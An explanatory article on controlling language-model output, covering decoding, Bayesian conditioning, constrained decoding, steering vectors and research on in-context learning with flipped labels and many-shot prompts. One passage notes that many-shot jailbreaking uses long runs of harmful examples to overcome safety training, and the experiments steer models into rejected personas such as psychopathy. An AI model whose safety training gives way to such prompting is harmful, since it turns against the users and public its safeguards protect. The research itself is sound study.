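# Controlling a pretrained language model's text: examples in the prompt versus learned control signals

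## What does it mean to control a language model's text?

Controlled text generation means making a language model write text with a chosen attribute, such as a sentiment, a topic, a length, a level of formality or the absence of insults. A control signal is anything supplied to the model to change the attributes of what it writes. There are two broad kinds. In the first, called in-context learning, a user puts worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. In the second, a developer learns a signal from data: a trained vector that precedes the input, a classifier that reweights the output, a label used in the training text, or a direction to add to the model's internal activations. Examples are easy to supply and need no access to the model's internals, but they provide only part of the control that people want.

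### From prompt to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" until recently because they receive the word as one or a few tokens rather than as ten letters. For the same reason, attributes defined over letters are probably harder to control than attributes defined over words.

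Each token becomes an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through the layers of a neural network, which outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

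Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) produces generic, repetitive text. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probability (sampling) gives more variety but occasionally produces something odd, because there are so many rare tokens that one of them is sometimes drawn. Most systems compromise by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. Temperature changes how predictable the text is, but it can't be set to make a film review more positive.

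The transformer is the stack of layers between embeddings and logits, in which a step called attention lets earlier tokens affect later ones. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's current vector. To update token *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, using a scaled dot product, and a softmax turns the results into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, in the notation of the textbook chapter *The Transformer*. Attention thus gives "bank" different vectors after "river" and after "I deposited money at the". Prompts work because of attention too, since anything early in the context, whether a worked example or a trained vector that corresponds to no word, contributes keys and values that every later token can use. Because the weights sum to one, more weight on one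 part of the context means less on the rest.

What the model then writes depends on its training. Pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction on vast amounts of text, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early GPT model wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Instruction tuning continues the training on pairs of instructions and responses, scoring only the prediction of the response, and later stages reward answers that people prefer. The tuned model still predicts tokens, but a helpful answer is now the probable continuation of a request. A plain instruction (zero-shot prompting) is therefore the natural first thing to try with such a model, and few-shot prompting adds a handful of worked examples. Much of the older research on control used base models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which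 responded poorly to plain instructions.

### The distribution one would like to sample from

Write *x* for a whole text and *a* for the attribute. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives p(x), the probability that the model writes exactly that text. The user wants texts from p(x | a), the distribution of the model's texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

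p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

The denominator is the same for every text, so p(x | a) is proportional to p(x) p(a | x). In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the prior and p(a | x) the likelihood. The prior reflects the model's knowledge of fluent language, and the likelihood is the probability that a given text has the attribute. For sentiment, the likelihood can come from a classifier trained on labelled reviews.

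Suppose a film review must be positive, and suppose the model has only three ways of finishing "The film was". The numbers are invented.

| Continuation | Probability under the model | Chance that it is positive | Product | Probability given "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a slow, joyless two hours | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.0345 | 0.11 |
| a warm and funny surprise | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.2700 | 0.86 |
| great great great great | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.03 |

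The likelihood lowers the rank of the sour review, and the prior lowers that of the gibberish, which the classifier alone would have ranked first. The products sum to 0.3145, which is p(a), the probability that the model writes a positive review unprompted.

Nobody can fill in the table for a real model, because p(a) is a sum over every possible string. Xefteri and colleagues note that computing this sum and sampling exactly from p(x | a) are both generally intractable. The difficulty remains when working token by token. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out that the chance of an unfinished text ending up with the attribute depends on all its possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. The likelihood also comes from a trained classifier that only approximates what a reader would say, so even a perfect sampler would reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

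Approximating the identity can still greatly improve control. Xefteri and colleagues wanted to generate sentences with a prescribed syntactic tree. Their method extends many partial sentences in parallel, weights each by how well a syntactic tagger scores it against the tree, then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. With a well-chosen way of proposing tokens, this raised GPT-2 large's F1 score, which measures agreement with the requested tree on a scale of 0 to 100, from 12.31 to 93.69 without reducing fluency. GPT-4, a far larger model, had difficulty with the same task under both zero-shot and few-shot prompting, so model size alone does not explain where prompting falls short.

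### Tendencies and conditions

*A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021) distinguishes soft control, which directs the mood or general topic of a text, from hard control, which enforces an explicit constraint, such as the presence of a particular word. In the identity, p(a | x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 under soft control but must be 0 or 1 under hard control. In the hard case, p(x | a) is therefore the model's own distribution with the texts that violate the constraint removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. The two kinds of control can overlap, since a text that must contain "goalkeeper" and "penalty" will probably be about football.

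Rejection sampling, an exact method for hard control, draws complete texts and discards those that break the rule. It is inefficient when the model rarely satisfies the rule, since a rule satisfied by one text in a thousand takes a thousand drafts on average. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of drafts needed by using failed ones to identify openings to avoid, and it keeps the distribution exact. The common shortcut is constrained decoding, which at every step forbids the tokens that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) observes that this samples from the wrong conditional distribution.

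Constrained decoding can enforce a rule every time and make the text worse as a result. Suppose a review must end in "masterpiece", and the model opens with "Avoid this" 90 per cent of the time and "A true" the other 10. Only 1 per cent of its continuations of "Avoid this" end in the required word, against 90 per cent for "A true". Under exact conditioning, about ten reviews in eleven would therefore begin "A true". Constrained decoding only ensures that the rule can still be satisfied, which is the case after either opening, so nine reviews in ten still begin "Avoid this" and then have to turn abruptly towards "masterpiece".

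### Where a signal can enter

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, sorts control methods by the part of the model they act on: the input, the weights or architecture, the internal state, or the output. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so does the training that gives control codes their meaning. Most other methods leave the weights unchanged and act on the input, the internal state or the output.

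The earliest place to control a model's text is the prompt, where anyone with a text box can put instructions and examples. At the next stage, a developer can insert vectors that gradient descent has tuned and that need not match any token. Knappich and Schrader (2023), in *Controllable Active-Passive Voice Generation using Prefix Tuning*, gave a frozen GPT-2 five such vectors for turning facts into sentences, plus two more for the grammatical voice they wanted. Later still, the developer can alter the activations while the network runs. One method in the IBM toolkit takes pairs of completions with and without a behaviour, averages the difference in activations between them, and adds a multiple of that average at a chosen layer. Inserting vectors and altering activations both require access to the model's internals.

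In guided decoding, the program adjusts the next-token probabilities before picking a token, for instance by using a classifier's score. Another method leaves generation unchanged, produces several finished texts and keeps the best, which requires only a way to score the texts and enough compute to generate them. Methods that act at different stages can also be combined. On a test of truthfulness with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Miehling and colleagues found that rescaling attention towards the instruction and searching over outputs could together give a better balance of truthful and informative answers than either did alone.

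### What good control requires

Control is usually measured by control effectiveness, the share of generated texts that a human or automatic judge finds to have the requested attribute. This measure is narrow, and *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows stricter notions from control theory. A target is reachable from a given starting text if some available input leads the model to it. A model is controllable over a range of targets if it can reach all of them from every starting text. It is calibrated if its output changes in step with the request, so that asking for somewhat more formality yields somewhat more.

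Their small example has four conversation openings and requests for sentences of one to ten words. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, they form the controllable set at a threshold of 75 per cent of openings. A length that works from only one opening would still count as reachable, but it would be of little use.

Cheng and colleagues found that a model could cover much of a scale without reliably hitting the value requested. They asked models for stories at a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the conversation run for five turns, with feedback after each miss. Given no examples, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could cover the whole scale. Larger models covered more of it, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average after a single turn, compared with 0.33 for formalities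 chosen at random. Gemma3-4B was poorly calibrated on formality but almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a string of a certain length. Control therefore depends on both the model and the task, and the guarantees that Cheng and colleagues derive hold only for the prompts and starting texts from which they sampled.

Controlled text must also remain good in other respects. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, require that it stay fluent, helpful and diverse; their example of failure is advice on growing tomatoes that is on topic but ungrammatical. Knappich and Schrader's most forceful training method raised the share of sentences in the requested voice from 76 to 95 per cent, but BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference sentences, fell from 54.25 to 44.67 on the original task. More force can also reduce control. When Miehling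 and colleagues increased the attention rescaling past a certain strength, response quality fell, and so did obedience to the instruction, which the rescaling was meant to improve.

Controlling one attribute of a text can also change others that the user didn't ask to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a point in a space whose axes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A rewriting request specifies a move from the text's current point to a target point. Moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction is miscalibration, and movement at right angles to that direction is a side effect. On 2,048 rewriting goals, Llama-3.3-70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718, on a scale where 0 means that none of the movement was unrequested and 1 means that all of it was. Rewording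 the prompt did not help. Picking the best of many attempts did, so the model could produce good rewrites, but finding them took a great deal of sampling. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so the exact figures will have aged, but a single success rate still cannot distinguish miscalibration from side effects.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Researchers often use perplexity to measure how control affects other qualities of the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It equals the *n*th root of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the text and *n* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty at each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers often score controlled text with a separate model and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. However, repetitive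 text also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, and figures from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare.

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) compares whole distributions. If q(x) is the distribution of texts under control and p(x) the original one, then

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Control changes the probability of each text by some factor, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over texts the controlled model writes. It is zero if control changed nothing and grows as the model moves further from its original distribution. Guaranteeing a hard constraint that the original model satisfies with probability p(a) requires a divergence of at least log 1/p(a), and exact conditioning achieves this minimum.

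In the film-review example, exact conditioning raises the expected share of positive reviews from 31 to 81 per cent, at a divergence of 0.74 (using natural logarithms throughout). A system that always wrote "a warm and funny surprise" would reach 90 per cent at a divergence of 1.20, but would lose all its variety. One that always wrote "great great great great" would reach 100 per cent at a divergence of 4.6.

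## How do examples in a prompt change what a model writes?

To predict the next word well, a language model has to estimate what kind of text it is continuing, since "The patient was" leads to different words in a medical report than in a joke. According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model learns many latent tasks during pretraining, which are regular ways of continuing text that the training data doesn't name. The examples in a prompt then raise the probability of the tasks that fit them. Researchers call this probability the model's belief in a task. If this account is right, examples should give strong control over tasks the model can already do, and the number needed should depend on how improbable the task was beforehand.

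### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate the account with a short prompt. It states that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt never asks for a nationality, and "a physicist" would also have been true, but both examples give a nationality, as biographies often do right after the name. In symbols, with *c* standing for a latent task,

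p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

The model's prediction is the average of the predictions for each task, weighted by the probability of that task given the prompt. As examples accumulate, the weight concentrates on one task.

Bayes' rule determines the weights, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose a task starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 0.1) and each example is four times as probable under this task as under the alternatives. Each example then multiplies the odds by four, so two examples bring them to 16 to 9 (a probability of 0.64) and four bring them to 256 to 9 (0.97). In natural logarithms, the odds start at −2.2 and rise by 1.4 with each example.

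A prompt full of examples is an odd document, however, because no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the task if each example supplies more evidence about it than the unnatural joins between examples take away. With enough examples, the model's predictions then become as accurate as the task allows. Longer examples also help, because the inputs, as well as the answers, are evidence about the task. The proof covers an artificial language in which each document comes from one of several hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit words.

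Xie and colleagues also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of such text, with five latent tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the pretraining text contained only one task or when the prompt came from a task outside the five. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, probably because the unfamiliar format interfered with the model's predictions at first, but it recovered with more examples.

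The proof applies as the number of examples goes to infinity, so it is of little use for a prompt with room for only ten. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) that a finite number of examples is enough, and that this number grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. They assume that every task has at least some minimum probability in the pretraining data, since a task with an arbitrarily small probability would be nearly impossible to recognise. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

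A rival theory is that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent that the network carries out while it reads the prompt. Wies and colleagues object that the work behind this theory shows only that a transformer could do this, and doesn't explain why pretraining on natural text would produce the necessary weights.

### Do the answers in the examples matter?

If examples only identify a task, they should still work when their answers are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving the examples random labels on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The scores of six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, generally fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Scores fell more when the example inputs came from an unrelated source (3 to 16 points for most models) or when random English words replaced the labels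 (5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself). Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the model what the inputs look like and which answers are possible.

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from the answers in a prompt's examples. In a task with two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the examples support the usual meaning of "positive" and its reverse about equally. The model then relies on its prior, which strongly favours the usual meaning. Flipping every label is a stricter test because every example then contradicts the prior.

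Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, while that of small models hardly changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override prior knowledge as they get larger, and *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same pattern in other model families. Size can't be the only factor, since even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored no lower than chance.

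Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. When the prompt's labels were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM against the true labels fell as low as 31 per cent, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below the level of guessing. The tuned versions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", which don't conflict with anything the model has already learned. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones, although the training included no flipped labels.

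Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with both earlier studies. They measured the probabilities that models gave to the labels as well as the accuracy of the top answer. The probabilities showed that random labels almost always made predictions worse on tasks the model could do at all. Accuracy can miss this harm because a model can keep the same top answer while giving it a much lower probability. Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in pretraining, in which the model had to tell which of two researchers had written a private message. Nearly all the models did better than chance. They may have learned about authorship in general during pretraining, but they couldn't have learned how these two people write. Examples can therefore teach a new relationship within a familiar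 kind of task, so "identifying" is too narrow a word for their effect.

Kossen and colleagues found that models given examples with flipped labels moved towards the new meaning but stayed less certain than with ordinary labels. This gap levelled off as examples were added. An instruction explaining that the labels were flipped helped only at first. Examples near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones. An ideal Bayesian learner with a fixed task would show neither the plateau nor the stronger influence of later examples, so the Bayesian account of learning from examples is at best an approximation.

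The plateau may partly reflect the short prompts that models could accept in 2023. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could accept a million tokens at once. They found that enough examples, sometimes hundreds, could override biases from pretraining that a handful of examples left in place.

Later work has also weakened the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B eight flipped examples of film-review sentiment. Its accuracy fell from 90 per cent with no examples to 47 per cent, and about 53 per cent of its answers followed the flipped labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompting cannot redefine what labels mean in models of this size. But on sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by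 only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing at eight examples, the most tested.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned label-flipped tasks from examples. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model did so on some tasks when it wrote out its reasoning first. The task still matters, however. One puzzle in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Examples alone worked badly on it, while fine-tuning worked much better.

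Examples can also override what recent models that accept images learned in training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. When counting things in these pictures without examples, the models gave many correct answers a probability near zero. Sixteen examples raised the probability of correct answers substantially and left the probabilities for ordinary pictures largely unchanged.

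*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) presents a case that is harder to explain with the Bayesian account. Six base models with up to 8 billion parameters had to classify descriptions of dogs and cats after seeing eight examples, all labelled "cat". Their accuracy on dogs was at most 12 per cent, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. This part of the result fits the account, since eight identical answers are good evidence for a task whose answer is always "cat".

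Liu then used a mix of nonsense words as labels and argued that a Bayesian learner should find them uninformative and fall back on "dog". Four models instead gave 42 to 67 per cent of the probability to the nonsense words in the prompt, and less than 0.2 per cent to "dog". The argument isn't decisive, because "answer with one of these words" could itself be a latent task, but the result still shows how strongly examples restrict the possible answers. In one model, the middle layers encoded the correct animal even after eight "cat" labels, and later layers overrode it.

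### An equation for the effect of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn the Bayesian account into a formula that predicts how many examples a model needs. They allow only two possibilities, the target behaviour and everything else. If L is the log-odds of the target behaviour, then

L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

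and the probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as L increases.

The constant *b* is the prior log-odds, before any examples, and is negative for a behaviour the model rarely shows. *N* is the number of examples, all consistent with the target, and γ sets how much evidence they provide. In the odds calculation above, every example added the same amount of evidence, so the total grew in proportion to *N*. Earlier studies found that models gain less from each further example, and the exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the gains shrink.

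The term *a·m* represents a steering vector, a direction that a developer adds to the model's activations. *m* is the strength of the steering, and *a* is its effect per unit of strength. If the log-odds of a behaviour depend linearly on the activations, adding a fixed direction shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change to the prior, and examples as evidence.

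In an invented case, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The table gives the probability of the target behaviour for this case, for the same case with a less favourable prior, and for the original case with a steering term of +3.

| Examples | b = −6 | b = −12 | b = −6, steering +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
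| 4 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |

The crossover, where the target behaviour becomes more likely than not, comes when L reaches zero. Solving for the number of examples gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the first case, the crossover is at (6/1.5)², or 16 examples. Doubling the size of the negative prior moves it to 64 examples. Steering by +3 halves the distance the examples have to cover, so the crossover moves to 4.

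The formula also explains why examples can seem to do nothing and then suddenly work. With b = −6 and no steering, the first example adds 1.5 to the log-odds, more than any later one, but raises the probability by less than one percentage point. The seventeenth adds about 0.18 but raises the probability by nearly five points, because the S-curve is steepest at the crossover. Someone who tried four examples and saw the behaviour 5 per cent of the time might wrongly conclude that examples don't work. Bigelow and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of harmful examples overcomes a model's safety training.

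### How well the equation predicts real models

Most of the tests used personas that instruction-tuned models normally reject, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 example questions with answers that fitted the persona, followed by a question about whether a given statement was something the model would say. The correct answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that always agreed would have been right only half the time. Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

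For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona. To test the equation on data it had not been fitted to, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing averages from the rest. Over five personas, the average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.98 and 0.97 for the other two models.

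Correlations this high are easier to reach when many of the values lie close to 0 or 1, as they did here. The crossover points are probably a better test, and for Llama-3.1-8B the predicted and actual crossovers had a correlation of 0.97. Since only steering strengths were left out of the fit, neither correlation shows that the equation would hold for prompts much longer than 128 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues also tried a flipped-label task, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" exchanged meanings in sentences from financial news. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, even though the task has three answers and the equation assumes two possibilities. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. A very low prior for the rearranged meanings would explain both this and why small models tended to keep the usual meanings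 in studies that stopped at eight or sixteen examples.

The equation's steering term is accurate only over a limited range of steering strengths. Very strong steering pushed answers towards chance, even when the prompt contained many examples. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise found that log-odds change almost linearly at small strengths, but that the effect decays at larger ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) treats the effects of prompts and steering as additive, but only within the range where both act predictably.

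These results have other limits. The equation describes averages over many prompts, so it can't predict whether a particular set of examples will work. It treats a behaviour as either present or absent, which suits a yes/no persona better than a degree of formality. The tests measured the probability of a one-word answer, not the quality of a longer text. Most of them used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, although a further test on Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98.

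Within these limits, examples gave almost complete control. After long prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the persona's answer nearly every time, except at extreme steering strengths. The 70-billion-parameter model began to match the personas after only a few examples. Examples worked this well partly because Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviours that a capable model could perform but rarely did, and that they expected to reach nearly 100 per cent within 128 examples. For a behaviour with no counterpart in what the model learned in pretraining, *b* would in effect be minus infinity, and no number of examples could raise the log-odds to zero.

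## How much control do examples give in practice?

Bigelow and colleagues tested personas using questions with only two possible answers, and with enough examples the models gave the right one nearly every time. Users often want something harder, such as a particular degree of formality, an exact length or a dozen requirements at once. How much examples help with such requests depends on the model, the examples the user picks, and how well the model already follows a plain instruction.

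### Hitting a point on a scale

For Cheng and colleagues, a model's controllable set contains the values that it can reach from nearly all openings of a conversation. Nobody can try every possible request, so they sample them. They divide the scale into N bands, send m random requests from one opening, and note which bands the outputs fall in. If a band receives at least a share p of all outputs, the chance that m requests all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such band is then at most N(1 − p)^m, and keeping this below δ requires

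m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten bands, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 104 requests. If the procedure is repeated from other openings, the bands that appear every time give an estimate of the controllable set.

In the five-turn formality task, a trained classifier scored each story's formality, with an error tolerance of 0.1. After a miss, the next message stated whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. In one version, the first request also included five very short stories, with formalities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.

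Without the examples, all three small models leaned towards formal text and did not cover the full scale. With the examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B's median error was then 0.09, well below the 0.25 of the 14-billion-parameter model without examples, although the larger model may have had only one turn.

Whether examples or feedback helped more depended on the model. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the scale after one turn with examples than after five turns without them, while the opposite was true for SmolLM3-3B.

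In the transcripts, Qwen3-4B picked the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words. When asked for 25.65 per cent formality, it extended the 25 per cent example, "Wow I'm so tired", into a complaint about being tired of the weather, which scored 12 per cent. After feedback, it complained about the rain and scored 25.24 per cent. The method failed near the top of the scale. When asked for 96.31 per cent, the model kept producing stiff commands to proceed somewhere, swapping "at once" for "immediately", and every attempt that received feedback scored above 99.6 per cent.

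Feedback did not make the outputs settle on the target either. They often overshot: after writing a story that was too informal, a model would write one that was too formal. Although the feedback gave the size and direction of the miss, the models had no access to the classifier and probably could not estimate how many words to change for a shift of 0.1. The overshoot was more visible in Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B when they had examples.

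A model can also be capable of producing every value without reliably producing the one requested. For example, a model that answers a request for formality v with a text of formality 1 − v covers the whole scale, so it is fully controllable, but a user who doesn't know the rule will nearly always get the wrong text. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in two image generators, which could produce every level of colour saturation, but with a correlation below 0.1 between the level requested and the level produced. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as asked, but from some openings it could not produce both kinds.

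Success on formality did not carry over to other attributes. When Cheng and colleagues used five examples again to ask for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61 per cent of the range and SmolLM3-3B covered 18 per cent. Qwen3-4B, the best model on formality, covered 7 per cent and tended to produce stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".

### Which examples, and in what order

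The five formality examples were evenly spaced along the scale. Early research found that prompts could fail when examples were chosen less carefully. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that the prompt's format, the choice of examples and even their order could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best then known. They traced this to three biases, listed in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025): models favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the pretraining data. Lu and colleagues (2022) reported that order alone could change accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

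Zhao and colleagues measured the bias and corrected for it. They replaced the test input with a content-free one, such as "N/A", and recorded the model's answer. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, where an unbiased model would give 0.5 to each. If a real review then gets 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", dividing by the biased values gives 0.86 and 1.33. Rescaling these to sum to one gives "negative" a probability of 0.61, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but it requires access to the label probabilities and a short list of possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to the tone of a long text.

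Order still matters in newer models, though much less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ten sets of examples, each in ten different orders. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the set changed. These figures are not directly comparable to Lu and colleagues' 30 points, which was a gap between extremes. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points means the gap between the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points.

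Larger open models were generally less sensitive to the order of the examples than small ones. GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model tested, was more sensitive than most of the open models, and Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5. They could find a good order by trying 64 to 128 orders on a few hundred labelled questions. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set, so the search has to be repeated for each task.

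The balance of labels in the examples can still have large effects. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They gave it four examples of judged answers and kept the answers it had to judge the same. With two acceptances and two rejections, the model accepted about 55 per cent of answers on one dataset, close to the 56.5 per cent that human annotators accepted. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86 per cent. Using one acceptance and three rejections had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tends to accept answers, so examples of rejection first have to cancel that tendency.

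Only one set of examples was skewed towards acceptance, and it also contained a different mix of questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. However, a check with single examples also found higher measured accuracy after an example of acceptance than after one of rejection, by 5 to 7 points.

The same experiments show how easily a lucky example can mislead a researcher. Accuracy on one dataset ranged from 53 to 71 per cent across five choices of a single example. With the best choice, accuracy was 16 points higher than with no example, but the average gain was 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

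Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found a similar dependence on labels when they tested five small models on whether one sentence follows from another. In four of the models, a single example labelled "entailment" (it does follow) usually worked better than an example with another label. The fifth, Mistral-7B, showed no significant difference. The label affected how often a model gave each answer. After an "entailment" example, the mix of answers from Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset almost matched the true mix. After a "neutral" example, about 30 per cent of its answers would have had to change to match it.

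### Where more examples stop helping

More examples reduce the influence of any one of them, and recent models can fit thousands in a prompt. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy often kept rising as the number of examples grew into the hundreds, especially on structured tasks. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B sort banking queries into 77 categories. Accuracy levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. Even with that many examples, shuffling them changed accuracy by 2 to 3 per cent.

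Choosing the examples most similar to the query worked best with 77 examples in total, but a random selection was better with many more, probably because the most similar examples mostly repeat each other. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the small one with shorter prompts, but the small one caught up as prompts grew, and the larger model's accuracy dropped at the longest prompts.

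Examples helped open-ended writing less than classification. Upasani and colleagues saw consistent but small improvements in translation, and *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that gains in translating into less widely used languages level off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. That is a small fraction of the million tokens the models could accept, and quality fell near that limit. These results matter for controlling text because writing in a requested style is more like translating than like sorting queries into categories.

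On other tasks the limit comes much sooner. Upasani and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after four examples when the examples contained long chains of reasoning about difficult science questions. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that the performance of four base models rose and then declined as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900 even in larger models. In Gupta, Isola and colleagues' *ReasonCACHE* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics fell as more examples were added to the prompt, but kept improving as more were used to train vectors.

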